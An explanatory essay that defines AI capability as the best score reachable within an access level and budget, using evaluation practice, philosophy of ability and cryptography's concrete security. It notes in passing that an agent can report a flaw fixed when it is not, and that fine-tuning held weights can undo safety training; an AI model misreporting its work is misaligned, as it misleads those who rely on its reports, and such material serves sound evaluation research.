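# Defining AI capability relative to an elicitation budget and an access level

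## How a trained model is put to work and tested

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can, or cannot, do some task to some standard. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and governments want them when they worry about misuse. The claims are usually shortened to "this model can do X", but what people get from a model depends on how they ask, what software they put around it, how many tries they allow, whether they can alter the model itself, and how much time and money they have. A claim that includes these limits describes capability relative to an elicitation budget and an access level. Elicitation is anything people do to or around a trained model to get its best performance on a task. The access level is what the person using the model can see and change.

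### From weights to an answer

A website's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and the owner wants a language model to fix the code. This example comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Anthropic notes in its documentation that a model fresh from this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, and that getting useful work from it often takes skilled prompting. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data. It makes the model more likely to respond to a request to fix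 a login page with a fix, rather than continue the text with similar complaints.

The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writing a corrected function takes a few hundred rounds. Because each pick is random, the same request can yield a working repair on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Users can often reduce the randomness. The limiting case is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token.

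The same token budget can cover different amounts of text in different models. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text now produces roughly 30% more tokens than with the company's older models.

The prompt is the text the user supplies, here a description of the flaw and perhaps the faulty file. The context window is the most text the model can draw on at once; Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory. In late 2026, Anthropic's main models each had a context window of a million tokens, according to the comparison table on Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Opus 5*. That is enough for several long novels, but a big company's code can exceed it.

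A model by itself only produces text. To repair a website, it needs tools for opening files, editing them and running tests. A harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies these tools. It reads the model's output, recognises a request such as "open the login file", carries it out, puts the result into the context window and lets the model continue. Engineers call the combination an agent, and Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

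Most people use a model through a chat window or an API, which lets their own programs send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They pay for use and have no access to the weights. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and fine-tune it, for instance on a few thousand examples of repaired login code.

### From runs to a score

An evaluation gives the model an input and applies a fixed rule to its output. In Anthropic's vocabulary, the login repair is a task, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader judges each trial. The graders here can be two unit tests, small programs that check whether the site now rejects an empty password and a missing one. A good grader checks the state of the website as well as the transcript, since an agent can report that the flaw is fixed when it isn't. Separate software, the evaluation harness,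 runs all the trials and adds up the results.

Suppose the tests pass in 75 of 100 trials. The obvious score is 75%, but Anthropic describes two others that can be estimated from the same results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With three independent attempts at 75% each, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both scores are correct, but pass@3 is the relevant one for a programmer who can run the tests and discard bad repairs, while pass^3 is relevant for a site owner who installs three repairs in a row without checking them.

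Low scores need a closer look than high ones, because faults in the test tend to push scores down. Anthropic writes that when the strongest current models fail a task in all of 100 trials, the task is most often broken. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found one such fault, where the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location. Claude Opus 4.5 also "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

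### Why developers and governments ask

A score that is somewhat too low does the seller of an ordinary product little harm, but it matters more when the skill is dangerous. The login page is already a mild case, since knowing how to repair such a flaw also helps an attacker find one.

The nations that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park mandated a series of reports on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks follow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 contributors in writing the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams at a major cybersecurity competition in 2025.

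Developers choosing safeguards, and ministries judging them, want to know what a determined user could get out of a model, which is much more informative than what a casual user gets on the first try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore tests models at the upper limit of their abilities. In AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, its staff describe trying better prompts, tools and harnesses, generating several candidate answers and choosing among them, and having groups of model copies criticise one another. They argue that without this work, testers may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious people could achieve. They add that malicious people differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so one upper limit will not describe them all.

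Such tests also have a different starting point from academic benchmarks. Beth Barnes, co-founder of the evaluation organisation METR, described the procedure to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* in July 2024. METR first asks whether an AI system could cause catastrophic harm, sketches how that might happen, and lists the activities the system would have to carry out. Only then does it build tasks that a computer can run and score. These tasks don't fully match the real activities, because testers can't let a model commit real crimes and must shorten a task that would take weeks to make it affordable.

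Comparisons between developers are even weaker. According to *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, governance proposals for the most advanced models assume that comparable third-party measurements exist, but the closest ones are tied to one vendor, cover a single capability, or cannot be combined into one profile. If two companies both report that their model "cannot" do something, one may have spent an afternoon trying to elicit it and the other a month.

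### The same weights, a different answer

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave a limited group of people API access to GPT-3, then its newest language model. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist in that group, reminded the others on 17 July that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern took the blame for the overwhelming majority of GPT-3's apparent failures, reporting that some other prompt and settings had eventually worked.

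A good answer shows that at least one prompt works, while a bad answer shows only that this prompt, with these settings, did not work this time. However, a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test by luck, so "prove" fits a working repair of a login page better than a correct "yes". Gwern's success rate is also one user's recollection, not a count. If untried prompts always left the question open, no amount of testing could support the claim that a model cannot do something. Testers can avoid this problem by stating how much searching the claim covers, which is the idea behind defining capability as the best result within a fixed effort.

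In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured how much one added sentence in a prompt could change a model's accuracy. They gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The baseline prompt contained the question and a cue for the answer. In the other condition, they added "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed the question and reasoning back in with a cue for the final number. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain the gap.

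They also set their results beside figures from earlier papers for other ways of asking, and for PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| How the model was used | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Preceded by solved examples, answers only | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 43.0 |
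| Preceded by examples with worked reasoning | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| "Let's think step by step", many samples, most common answer wins | – | 70.1 |
| Worked examples, many samples, most common answer wins | – | 74.4 |

Every result in a column comes from the same weights. A tester who had posed only bare questions would have reported that PaLM could solve about one problem in eight, when it could solve three in four with better elicitation. Part of the gains in the table comes from using more computation on each problem, since written-out reasoning takes many more tokens than a bare number, and a vote among samples multiplies that again.

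Other results in the paper show that a jump in score is not always evidence of hidden ability. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so blind guessing gets about half of them right. The baseline scored 12.7% and the step-by-step prompt 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues changed only the cue for the final answer, to "The answer is", the baseline rose to 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt scored 52.3%. The first baseline had most likely produced answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. On MultiArith and GSM8K, the same change of cue made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by about four points under the original cue. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, later analysed more than 100 papers on such prompts and found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

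Developers have since trained their models to write out reasoning without being asked, and prompting for it now helps much less. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step prompts gave such reasoning models marginal gains and took 20–80% more time. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises users to leave the instruction out because it is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance. Anthropic does not let users switch reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models of late 2026. On other models, reasoning is a default that users can often change. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, GPT-5.5 reasons at "medium" effort unless the user chooses otherwise, and the available settings vary by model and can include "none".

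So the result now depends on the tester's choice of settings rather than the wording of the prompt, and a careless choice can still make a model seem unable to do something it can do. OpenAI's reasoning models may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before the visible answer, and all of them count towards the output limit. If the limit is too low, the reply can break off before any answer appears. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. A tester who allowed 300 could easily record, wrongly, that the model cannot repair the login page.

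When METR evaluated GPT-4 before its release, it forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than METR had. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the surprises were at the low end of that forecast. Large gains did follow, but they came more from OpenAI's continued training of the model than from anybody's clever trick. Barnes still knew of no systematic way to confidently rule out that an untried method would work much better. This is one organisation's experience with a model that is now several generations old.

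"The model can repair the login page" is therefore an incomplete claim. It needs to specify who is using the model, such as the site's own engineer or a stranger who has never written a program, and whether their access stops at a chat window or extends to the weights. It also needs to specify which methods count, for example whether the user may build a harness or fine-tune the model. It needs two budgets, one for finding a good method and one for each attempt after that. Finally, it needs a success rule that determines whether one good repair in ten attempts is enough or the tests must pass every time.

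## Capability as the best result within a fixed effort

A single definition can hold most of these missing details. The capability of a model on a task, at a given access level and budget, is the highest expected score among all the methods that the access permits and the budget can pay for. As a formula:

C(M, T; A, B) = max E[S(M, T, h)], over all h in H(A) with cₛ(h) ≤ Bₛ and cᵣ(h) ≤ Bᵣ

M is the model, and T is the task, a pool of problems with a rule for scoring answers. A is the access level, and H(A) is the set of elicitation methods open to someone at that level, except those the claim rules out. A method h might be a prompt, a prompt inside a harness, or a round of fine-tuning followed by a prompt inside a harness. S is the score from applying h to M on a problem from T, and E is the average of S over the problems and the randomness of sampling.

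The budget B has two parts. The search budget Bₛ limits what people spend once, such as an engineer's week on a harness or the computing time for fine-tuning. The running budget Bᵣ limits what they spend on each attempt afterwards. Method h uses cₛ(h) of the search budget and cᵣ(h) of the running budget. A single total would hide a difference between users. A hobbyist with one broken login page won't build a harness for it but may let the model run all night, while a firm with a million pages to repair will spend months slightly reducing the resources each attempt uses.

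The boundary between M and h is partly a convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count everything else, including the sampling settings and the harness, as conditions around the model. Fine-tuning changes the function itself, so on their view it produces a second model. The formula instead treats fine-tuning as a method applied to the first model. This is reasonable when the search budget is small compared with the original training budget, and Harding and Sharadin agree that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. With no limit on the budget, fine-tuning is simply training, and we would learn little about the original model from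 the score.

### What follows from taking a maximum

Capability never falls as the budget grows, because every method that fit the smaller budget also fits the larger one, and the maximum is taken over those methods and perhaps some new ones. The same is true of access if the higher level includes everything in the lower one, but sometimes it doesn't. For example, someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, but doesn't get the search tool that the developer attaches to its chat window.

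Measured scores sometimes fall when a model is given a larger budget. The step-by-step prompt lowered text-davinci-002's score on everyday-knowledge questions by about four points, although it let the model write more. The score fell because the testers had switched to a worse method. The model's capability did not fall, since a user with the larger budget could still have used the shorter prompt.

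Defining capability as a maximum also makes precise the asymmetry that Gwern noticed in GPT-3's answers. One method within the budget that reaches 75% is enough to show that M can reach it, but the claim that M cannot reach 75% is true only if every method within the budget falls short.

A single lucky run does not show that a system has a working method, however. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could write a correct repair for the login page by chance, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing any particular 200-token repair is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if UNIFORM did produce a correct repair, hardly anyone would conclude that it can repair login pages.

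Philosophers disagree about how to describe such flukes. Mandelkern notes that it is natural to think that doing something shows one is able to do it, but equally natural to think that ability requires control, which a fluke lacks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a "simple" sense, but not in the "intentional" sense that involves control. The formula uses an expected score, so there is no need to pick a side. The die-roller's success rate is one in six, and a capability claim includes the rate it requires.

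The ranking of two models can also reverse as the budget grows. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Model P's developer trained it heavily to follow instructions. Model Q has had little training since pretraining but has seen more code. The task is to repair login flaws, and the user has the weights of both models.

| Search budget | Running budget | Best affordable method | Model P (invented) | Model Q (invented) |
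|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | A carefully worded prompt | 60% | 35% |
| $5,000 | $1 | A harness that runs the tests | 68% | 61% |
| $100,000 | $1 | Fine-tuning, then the same harness | 70% | 90% |

Q is more capable than P only in the third row. That result also depends on access. If the user had only an API without fine-tuning, the largest budget in this example would produce no better results than the middle one, and P would still be more capable.

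An upgrade can likewise lower a system's score at a fixed budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, gives a small example in which the task is to say whether two bits differ. The old system sees only the first bit and always answers "no", so it is right half the time. The new system sees both bits and could answer perfectly with enough resources, but at the old system's budget it produces only a rule that is always wrong. The example is contrived, but it shows that a system that is better at unlimited budget is not necessarily better at a given one.

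A fair comparison therefore requires equal budgets rather than equal prompts. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about HELM, a large evaluation project that gave every model the same prompts. They would look for the conditions in which each model does best, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, accepts that other prompts would raise scores and might change the ranking, but it treats prompts as part of the user's behaviour.

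### A good method may exist and nobody find it

Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Ability and possibility* that "Maisy can open the safe" is true in one sense and false in another. She has what he calls an effective ability, because she can dial those ten digits and dialling them opens the safe. She has the skill and opportunity, but she lacks the transparent ability because she doesn't know which digits to dial and would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe.

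The formula describes effective ability. The term cₛ(h) is the effort needed to put a method in place, such as typing the prompt, building the harness, or running the fine-tuning, for someone who already knows which method to use. Finding the right method takes additional effort, and how much depends on who is looking.

If the budget excludes the effort spent finding a prompt, some capability claims become trivially true. Suppose the task is to break into a particular company's computer systems. One possible prompt contains the complete attack code and asks the model to repeat it. Any model that can copy text would then "succeed" for a fraction of a cent, but anyone able to write that prompt would already have the attack code and wouldn't need the model.

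So a second quantity is needed. Let a be an actor, and let hₐ be the method that a ends up with after spending at most Bₛ on finding it and putting it in place, with each attempt costing at most Bᵣ. Then

F(M, T; A, B, a) = E[S(M, T, hₐ)],

where the average now also covers the actor's luck in searching. F can never exceed C, because every method the actor could end up with was already among the candidates for the maximum. The gap between them is what the actor loses by not knowing the best method in advance.

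Money and time can narrow that gap. If Maisy's lock had three digits and each try took ten seconds, she could try all 1,000 combinations in under three hours. With ten digits, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years. Yet both safes would open in seconds with the right combination. Cryptographers face the same problem with secret keys, so they base their definitions on the work needed to find the key.

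Claims about risk need F. A ministry wants to know what criminals will get out of a model, and it learns very little from the fact that some prompt works. If one working prompt were enough to show capability, "this model cannot help with the break-in" would be false of every model that can copy text, since the prompt could contain the plan. The ministry then could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. F also makes it much easier to support a claim that a model cannot do something. If a tester searches hard with a criminal's budget and skills and finds nothing, that is real evidence about F but weak evidence about C, which covers countless methods the tester never thought of.

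F depends on assumptions about people, and three of them can easily be wrong. The tester may not search as a criminal would. There may also be many criminals. If each has a 1% chance of finding a working method, and 1,000 of them search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. People also share what they find, and once somebody posts the combination, everyone who reads it has the transparent ability without searching. For a model whose weights are public, the search may go on for years and F could approach C, so C is still worth considering.

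### Lewis on what someone can do

The formula makes "can" depend on access and budget, and philosophers have treated the word in a similar way for decades. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) describes Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear view, so he can do it. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim can't do it. Lewis argues that both statements are true, because saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts.

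In Lewis's simpler example, an ape can't speak Finnish but Lewis can, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system. If the relevant facts also include his training, he can't, because he has never learned Finnish. Speakers may choose the narrower or the wider set of facts, but they mustn't switch between them in the middle of an argument.

Disputes about models often involve this switch. A developer may say that its model can't write working attack code, meaning through the chat window. A researcher who has fine-tuned the same model replies that it can. Both may be right, because they assume different access levels and budgets. Lewis also warns against inferring inability from one failure, since a sniper who misses because of a sudden noise was still able to hit the target.

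Lewis's account is too loose. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Garrett and Joaquin, 2026) opens a set of articles marking the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's paper, and in one of them Garrett offers counterexamples. Garrett's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Trump's being President, so the account absurdly implies that he can speak Finnish relative to that fact. It is also logically compatible with his never having learned the language, so even Lewis's own example fails if "compatible" means logically compatible. The formula avoids both problems because it has a fixed list of variables, which excludes irrelevant facts such as who is President, and because it replaces bare compatibility with a score that the model reaches on average.

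Garrett reports another objection, from James Van Cleve. A man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, and it doesn't help him to hear that he can relative to some facts but not others. This objection counts only against the idea that every set of facts is as good as any other. The man should use the facts of his actual situation. Similarly, a ministry should use the access and budgets of the people it worries about.

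Lewis came to prefer a different account, in notes found after his death. According to the summary that Garrett quotes, a person is able to do something if no obstacle prevents it. An obstacle counts only if it would not disappear "if things were just a little different." By that standard, a model's refusal is not an obstacle if it disappears when the user rewords the request. Garrett objects that the account fails to count some obvious inabilities, such as his inability to sit and stand at the same time.

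### When a model counts as trying

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models mostly use a definition much like the maximum, in which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. They think this definition is too broad. For example, if a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct answer without adding the two numbers.

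Harding and Sharadin base their remedy on the conditional analysis of ability. On this analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person has an ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In their version for models, a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

An output counts as an attempt at addition if being directed at addition best explains it, so "trying" here requires no will or inner effort. One proposed test has two parts. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't, such as writing "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". An output of 57 given only because the user ordered it fails the first part. If the user had instead asked for a random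 number between 50 and 60, and the model had happened to answer 57, the output would fail the second. Testers discard outputs that aren't attempts and measure how often the rest succeed.

The distinction helps explain what different interventions do. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from giving harmful ones. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model tries to do harmful things, not how well it does them when it tries. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do a task. A step-by-step prompt, by contrast, makes attempts more successful without making them more frequent.

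Averaging over a pool of problems, as the formula does, rules out some of the same cases. If someone fixes the instruction to output 57 in advance and then draws pairs of two-digit numbers at random for the model to add, the answer is right for 38 of the 8,100 possible pairs, or about 0.5%. Memorised answers are harder to deal with. Harding and Sharadin cite other researchers' finding that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard test of cause and effect, so its high score did not show that it could reason about causes. The remedy is to test the model on problems it has not seen. The distinction can matter less for misuse, because a criminal can use an attack whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

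Conditional analyses have a well-known weakness. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but his aversion makes it impossible for him to try, so it seems he can't take one. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case, in which a model's safety training works so perfectly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, yet it is natural to say that the training removed the ability. One possible repair they offer is to require that the result would follow from some action practically available to the model, meaning one it is reasonably likely to perform.

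Under the formula, the perfectly trained model scores zero at every budget for someone with only a chat window, but it may score very high for someone who holds the weights and can undo the training with a little fine-tuning. Given these scores, assessing a claim about misuse doesn't require settling whether the ability is "really" still there.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to the behavioural test. It can't distinguish two capabilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves nothing for the second part of the test. They also warn against claiming much when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. If a model attempts 2 repairs out of 100 and both work, it succeeds on 100% of its attempts but scores 2% overall, and a user who can't get it to try more often will get 2 repairs.

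More importantly, their account differs in setting no limit on how hard anyone may look for the right conditions. They mention in a footnote that the amount of fine-tuning needed might measure how difficult a capability is to elicit, but their definition doesn't use it. They also leave for another paper any claim about what people can do with a model, such as "inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M". Nearly all claims about misuse are of this kind, and they require a budget.

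### Whether "can" needs a budget at all

Ordinary speech suggests that "this model can do X" can have meaning before anybody states a budget. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve. Likewise, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that competence when the light is bad. Harding and Sharadin similarly want an ability to stay the same whichever method elicits it. A model's weights don't change with the user's budget either, so perhaps the ability is in the weights and the budget affects only how much of it shows.

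When ordinary speakers say what someone can do, they have limits in mind but leave them out because everyone assumes the same ones. The vase expert gets decent light and a few minutes. She doesn't get ten years and a chemistry laboratory, which would let many other people spot forgeries too. In a blog post, *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz imagines an elevator that can carry 5,000 kg only when the air is between 0 and 1 °C. He would say that it can carry the load, though somebody has to cool the air first. He accepts that the same sentence is false where nobody is considering such low temperatures. People mostly share the defaults for elevators and tennis players, but not for language models, because one reader imagines a casual question in a chat window and another imagines a hostile government with the model's weights.

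Removing the limits altogether is worse than leaving them unstated. With unlimited attempts and a set of tests that recognise a correct repair, UNIFORM will eventually repair the login page with near certainty. So will every other program that has some chance of producing each possible text. On any task with a reliable verifier, UNIFORM and the best model in the world would then differ only in how much effort they need to succeed.

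Some inabilities remain even with an unlimited budget. Liu notes that if a system receives identical input in two situations that call for opposite answers, no amount of computation will get it above 50% on the pair. For example, a model that can't open the login file can't tell which of two flaws the file contains, however long it reasons. This argument is elementary and doesn't depend on the rest of Liu's theory. In such cases, a claim that a model "cannot" do something doesn't need to specify a budget, but it still needs to specify the access level.

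The idea of an underlying competence is partly right, because the complete list of a model's best scores, one for each access level and budget, doesn't depend on who is using the model. That list, or a curve drawn through part of it, is the best candidate for what the weights contribute, and it carries more information than any single "can" or "cannot". If the curve lies above the required score at every budget anyone would consider, people can leave out the budget without losing information. For example, they can say that today's leading models can write grammatical English without adding "for under a dollar". If the curve crosses the required score somewhere between a hobbyist's budget and a government's, the claim that the model "can" do the task is neither true nor false until someone specifies which budget is meant.

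Testers can measure parts of such curves, for instance by raising the number of tokens or attempts, but each measured point is only the best result they found. A curve also shows the smallest budget at which a model reaches a required score. In the invented table, Model P reaches a required score of 65% somewhere between the first and second budgets, and Model Q between the second and third. For someone deciding how much protection a model needs, this minimum budget may be more useful than the score at a given budget.

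## How cryptography states what a bounded attacker can do

Cryptographers have published minimum budgets of this kind for decades. A cipher scrambles messages with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can read them. When cryptographers say that a cipher offers 128-bit security, they mean that an attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to have a good chance of success. Nobody can try every possible attack on a cipher, just as nobody can try every prompt on a model, but a bank still has to decide whether to rely on the cipher. Cryptographers therefore state exactly what an attacker may see and do and how much computation it may use, and claim that no attacker within those limits does much better than guessing.

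### An attack game

Alice sends Bob a message, and an eavesdropper, Eve, should learn nothing from the scrambled version, the ciphertext. It isn't enough that Eve can't recover the whole message. She may already know that it is either "sell" or "hold", in which case she needs only a hint. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, define security through a game that covers such cases. The attacker is a computer program, and it plays against a referee:

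1. The referee picks a random key and keeps it secret. It also settles on "left" or "right" for the whole game.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, one on the left and one on the right.
3. The referee encrypts the message on the side it settled on and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may repeat this up to q times, choosing each new pair in the light of earlier answers.
5. The attacker announces "left" or "right".

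The attacker's advantage is the probability that it announces "right" when the referee encrypts the right-hand messages, minus the probability that it announces "right" when the referee encrypts the left-hand ones. If the two probabilities are 80% and 30%, the advantage is 0.5. A program that flips a coin has an advantage of 0, and one that is always correct has an advantage of 1. The subtraction removes the credit for guessing that a raw score on yes-or-no questions includes.

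Suppose Alice's cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker submits "sell" on both sides and notes the ciphertext. Then it submits "sell" on the left and "hold" on the right. If the second ciphertext matches the first, the referee is encrypting the left side, and if not, the right. The attacker has an advantage of 1 after two queries and has learned nothing about the key. A scheme can be secure in this game only if it adds fresh randomness to each message or keeps track of the messages already sent.

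A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if the maximum advantage among attackers that run for at most t steps and make at most q queries is at most ε. This maximum has the same form as the capability formula, with attack programs in place of elicitation methods. Cryptographers call this approach concrete security. Bellare and colleagues, in a paper they presented in shorter form in 1997, credit it to Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, who used it in 1994 to analyse a way of authenticating messages.

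Time and queries have separate limits. Earlier researchers often tracked only running time, since a program can't make more queries than it has time for. But Bellare and colleagues point out that genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts are usually harder to get than computing time. Eve can rent more computers, but she has to wait for Alice to send more messages.

### Putting numbers into the claim

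AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, can use a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker that tries 2⁸⁰ of them finds the right one with probability 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. One computer trying a billion keys a second would need 38 million years to make that many attempts.

That calculation covers only one method, trying keys. A security claim covers every method within the budget, so it needs a further assumption. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, quote a conjecture by Bellare and Rogaway that supplies it:

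advantage against AES ≤ c₁ · (t/T)/2¹²⁸ + c₂ · q/2¹²⁸

Here c₁ and c₂ are small constants and T is the time for one AES encryption, so t/T is roughly the number of keys the attacker can try. The conjecture is, in effect, that nobody will find a method much better than trying keys. Bernstein and Lange complain that a conjecture with unspecified constants can't be proved wrong, and suggest 3 for both. An attacker with time for 2⁸⁰ encryptions and only a few queries would then have an advantage of at most about 3 × 2⁻⁴⁸.

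For DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977, Bellare and Rogaway's two denominators were far smaller, 2⁵⁵ for time and 2⁴⁰ for queries. A DES key has 56 bits. A computer that tests a million keys a second needs more than 2,000 years to test them all, so DES was safe from anyone with a single such machine. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, enough to test them all in about nine days. The number of keys hadn't changed since 1977, but the price of testing them had fallen. A limit stated in steps therefore stays accurate for longer than one stated in dollars, although someone choosing a cipher eventually has to convert steps into dollars.

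The query limit can matter even if the attacker can't try any keys. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks, and cipher block chaining (CBC) is a common way of linking the blocks of a long message. Bellare and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees n blocks gains an advantage of at most (n² − n)/2⁶⁴ from the chaining, plus twice its advantage against DES itself. They also found attacks that come close to this bound. When n reaches 2³², about 34 gigabytes of text, the bound is close to 1 and no longer guarantees any security, however good the cipher is. AES has 128-bit blocks, so the same amount of text adds only about 2⁻⁶⁶.

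### Why "polynomial time" is too coarse

Before concrete security, theorists mostly described attackers asymptotically, by how attacks scale as keys get longer. A scheme with keys of length k is secure in this sense if every attacker whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in k, such as k² or k⁵, has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every higher power of 1/k.

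This definition allows elegant proofs, but it gives no guarantee for any particular key length. If the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(k/8) steps, the scheme can count as secure because that number grows faster than any polynomial in the key length k. With a 128-bit key, though, the attack takes only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, steps. A scheme whose best attack takes k²⁰ steps counts as broken because k²⁰ is a polynomial, even though the attack on a 128-bit key would take 2¹⁴⁰ steps, far too many for anyone to finish.

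Bellare and colleagues compare the asymptotic approach to asking only whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, when most of the study of algorithms is about how quickly it can be solved. The four versions of the attack game they define are asymptotically equivalent but differ in concrete security. A scheme can be noticeably weaker under the left-or-right game than its security under one of the other games would suggest, and a user who relies on the weaker guarantee needs longer keys to compensate.

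Only the concrete version is usable for AI. A released model is a single fixed object with no key length to increase, so a claim about it has to include actual budgets rather than describe what happens "eventually".

### Access as part of the definition

Besides limiting the attacker's time and queries, cryptographers specify what she may ask by naming the type of attack. In a known-plaintext attack, Eve has some messages and their ciphertexts, but she didn't choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, she can have messages of her choice encrypted, as in the left-or-right game. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, she can also have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted.

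In the last version, Bellare and colleagues let the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one the referee sent. Without this restriction, the attacker would win every game, and no scheme could count as secure. A capability claim needs a similar rule against prompts that already contain the attack code.

A scheme that is secure at one access level can be useless at the next. Bellare and colleagues proved that three common ways of using a block cipher resist chosen-plaintext attacks within stated limits, and noted that simple, well-known attacks defeat all three once the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted. One of them, counter mode, combines the message bit by bit with a random-looking string, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The attacker flips one bit of the referee's ciphertext and asks for the result to be decrypted, which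 the rules permit because the altered ciphertext is a different one. The attacker then flips that bit back in the decrypted text to recover the message. Without decryption access, more time or more queries would hardly have helped.

The access assumed for one component also limits what anyone can claim about the whole system. Damgård (2001), in *From Known-Plaintext Security to Chosen-Plaintext Security*, showed that CBC built on a block cipher that resists known-plaintext attacks also resists them, but may still be vulnerable to a chosen-plaintext attack. Counter mode built on such a cipher may be vulnerable even to a known-plaintext attack.

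Cryptography always assumes that the attacker knows the system's design. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. Modern definitions include this principle because they take the maximum over all programs, including those written by someone who has studied the design in detail. A company that calls its model safe because outsiders don't know how its filters work is relying on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs advised against.

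### Attacks that exist but that nobody knows

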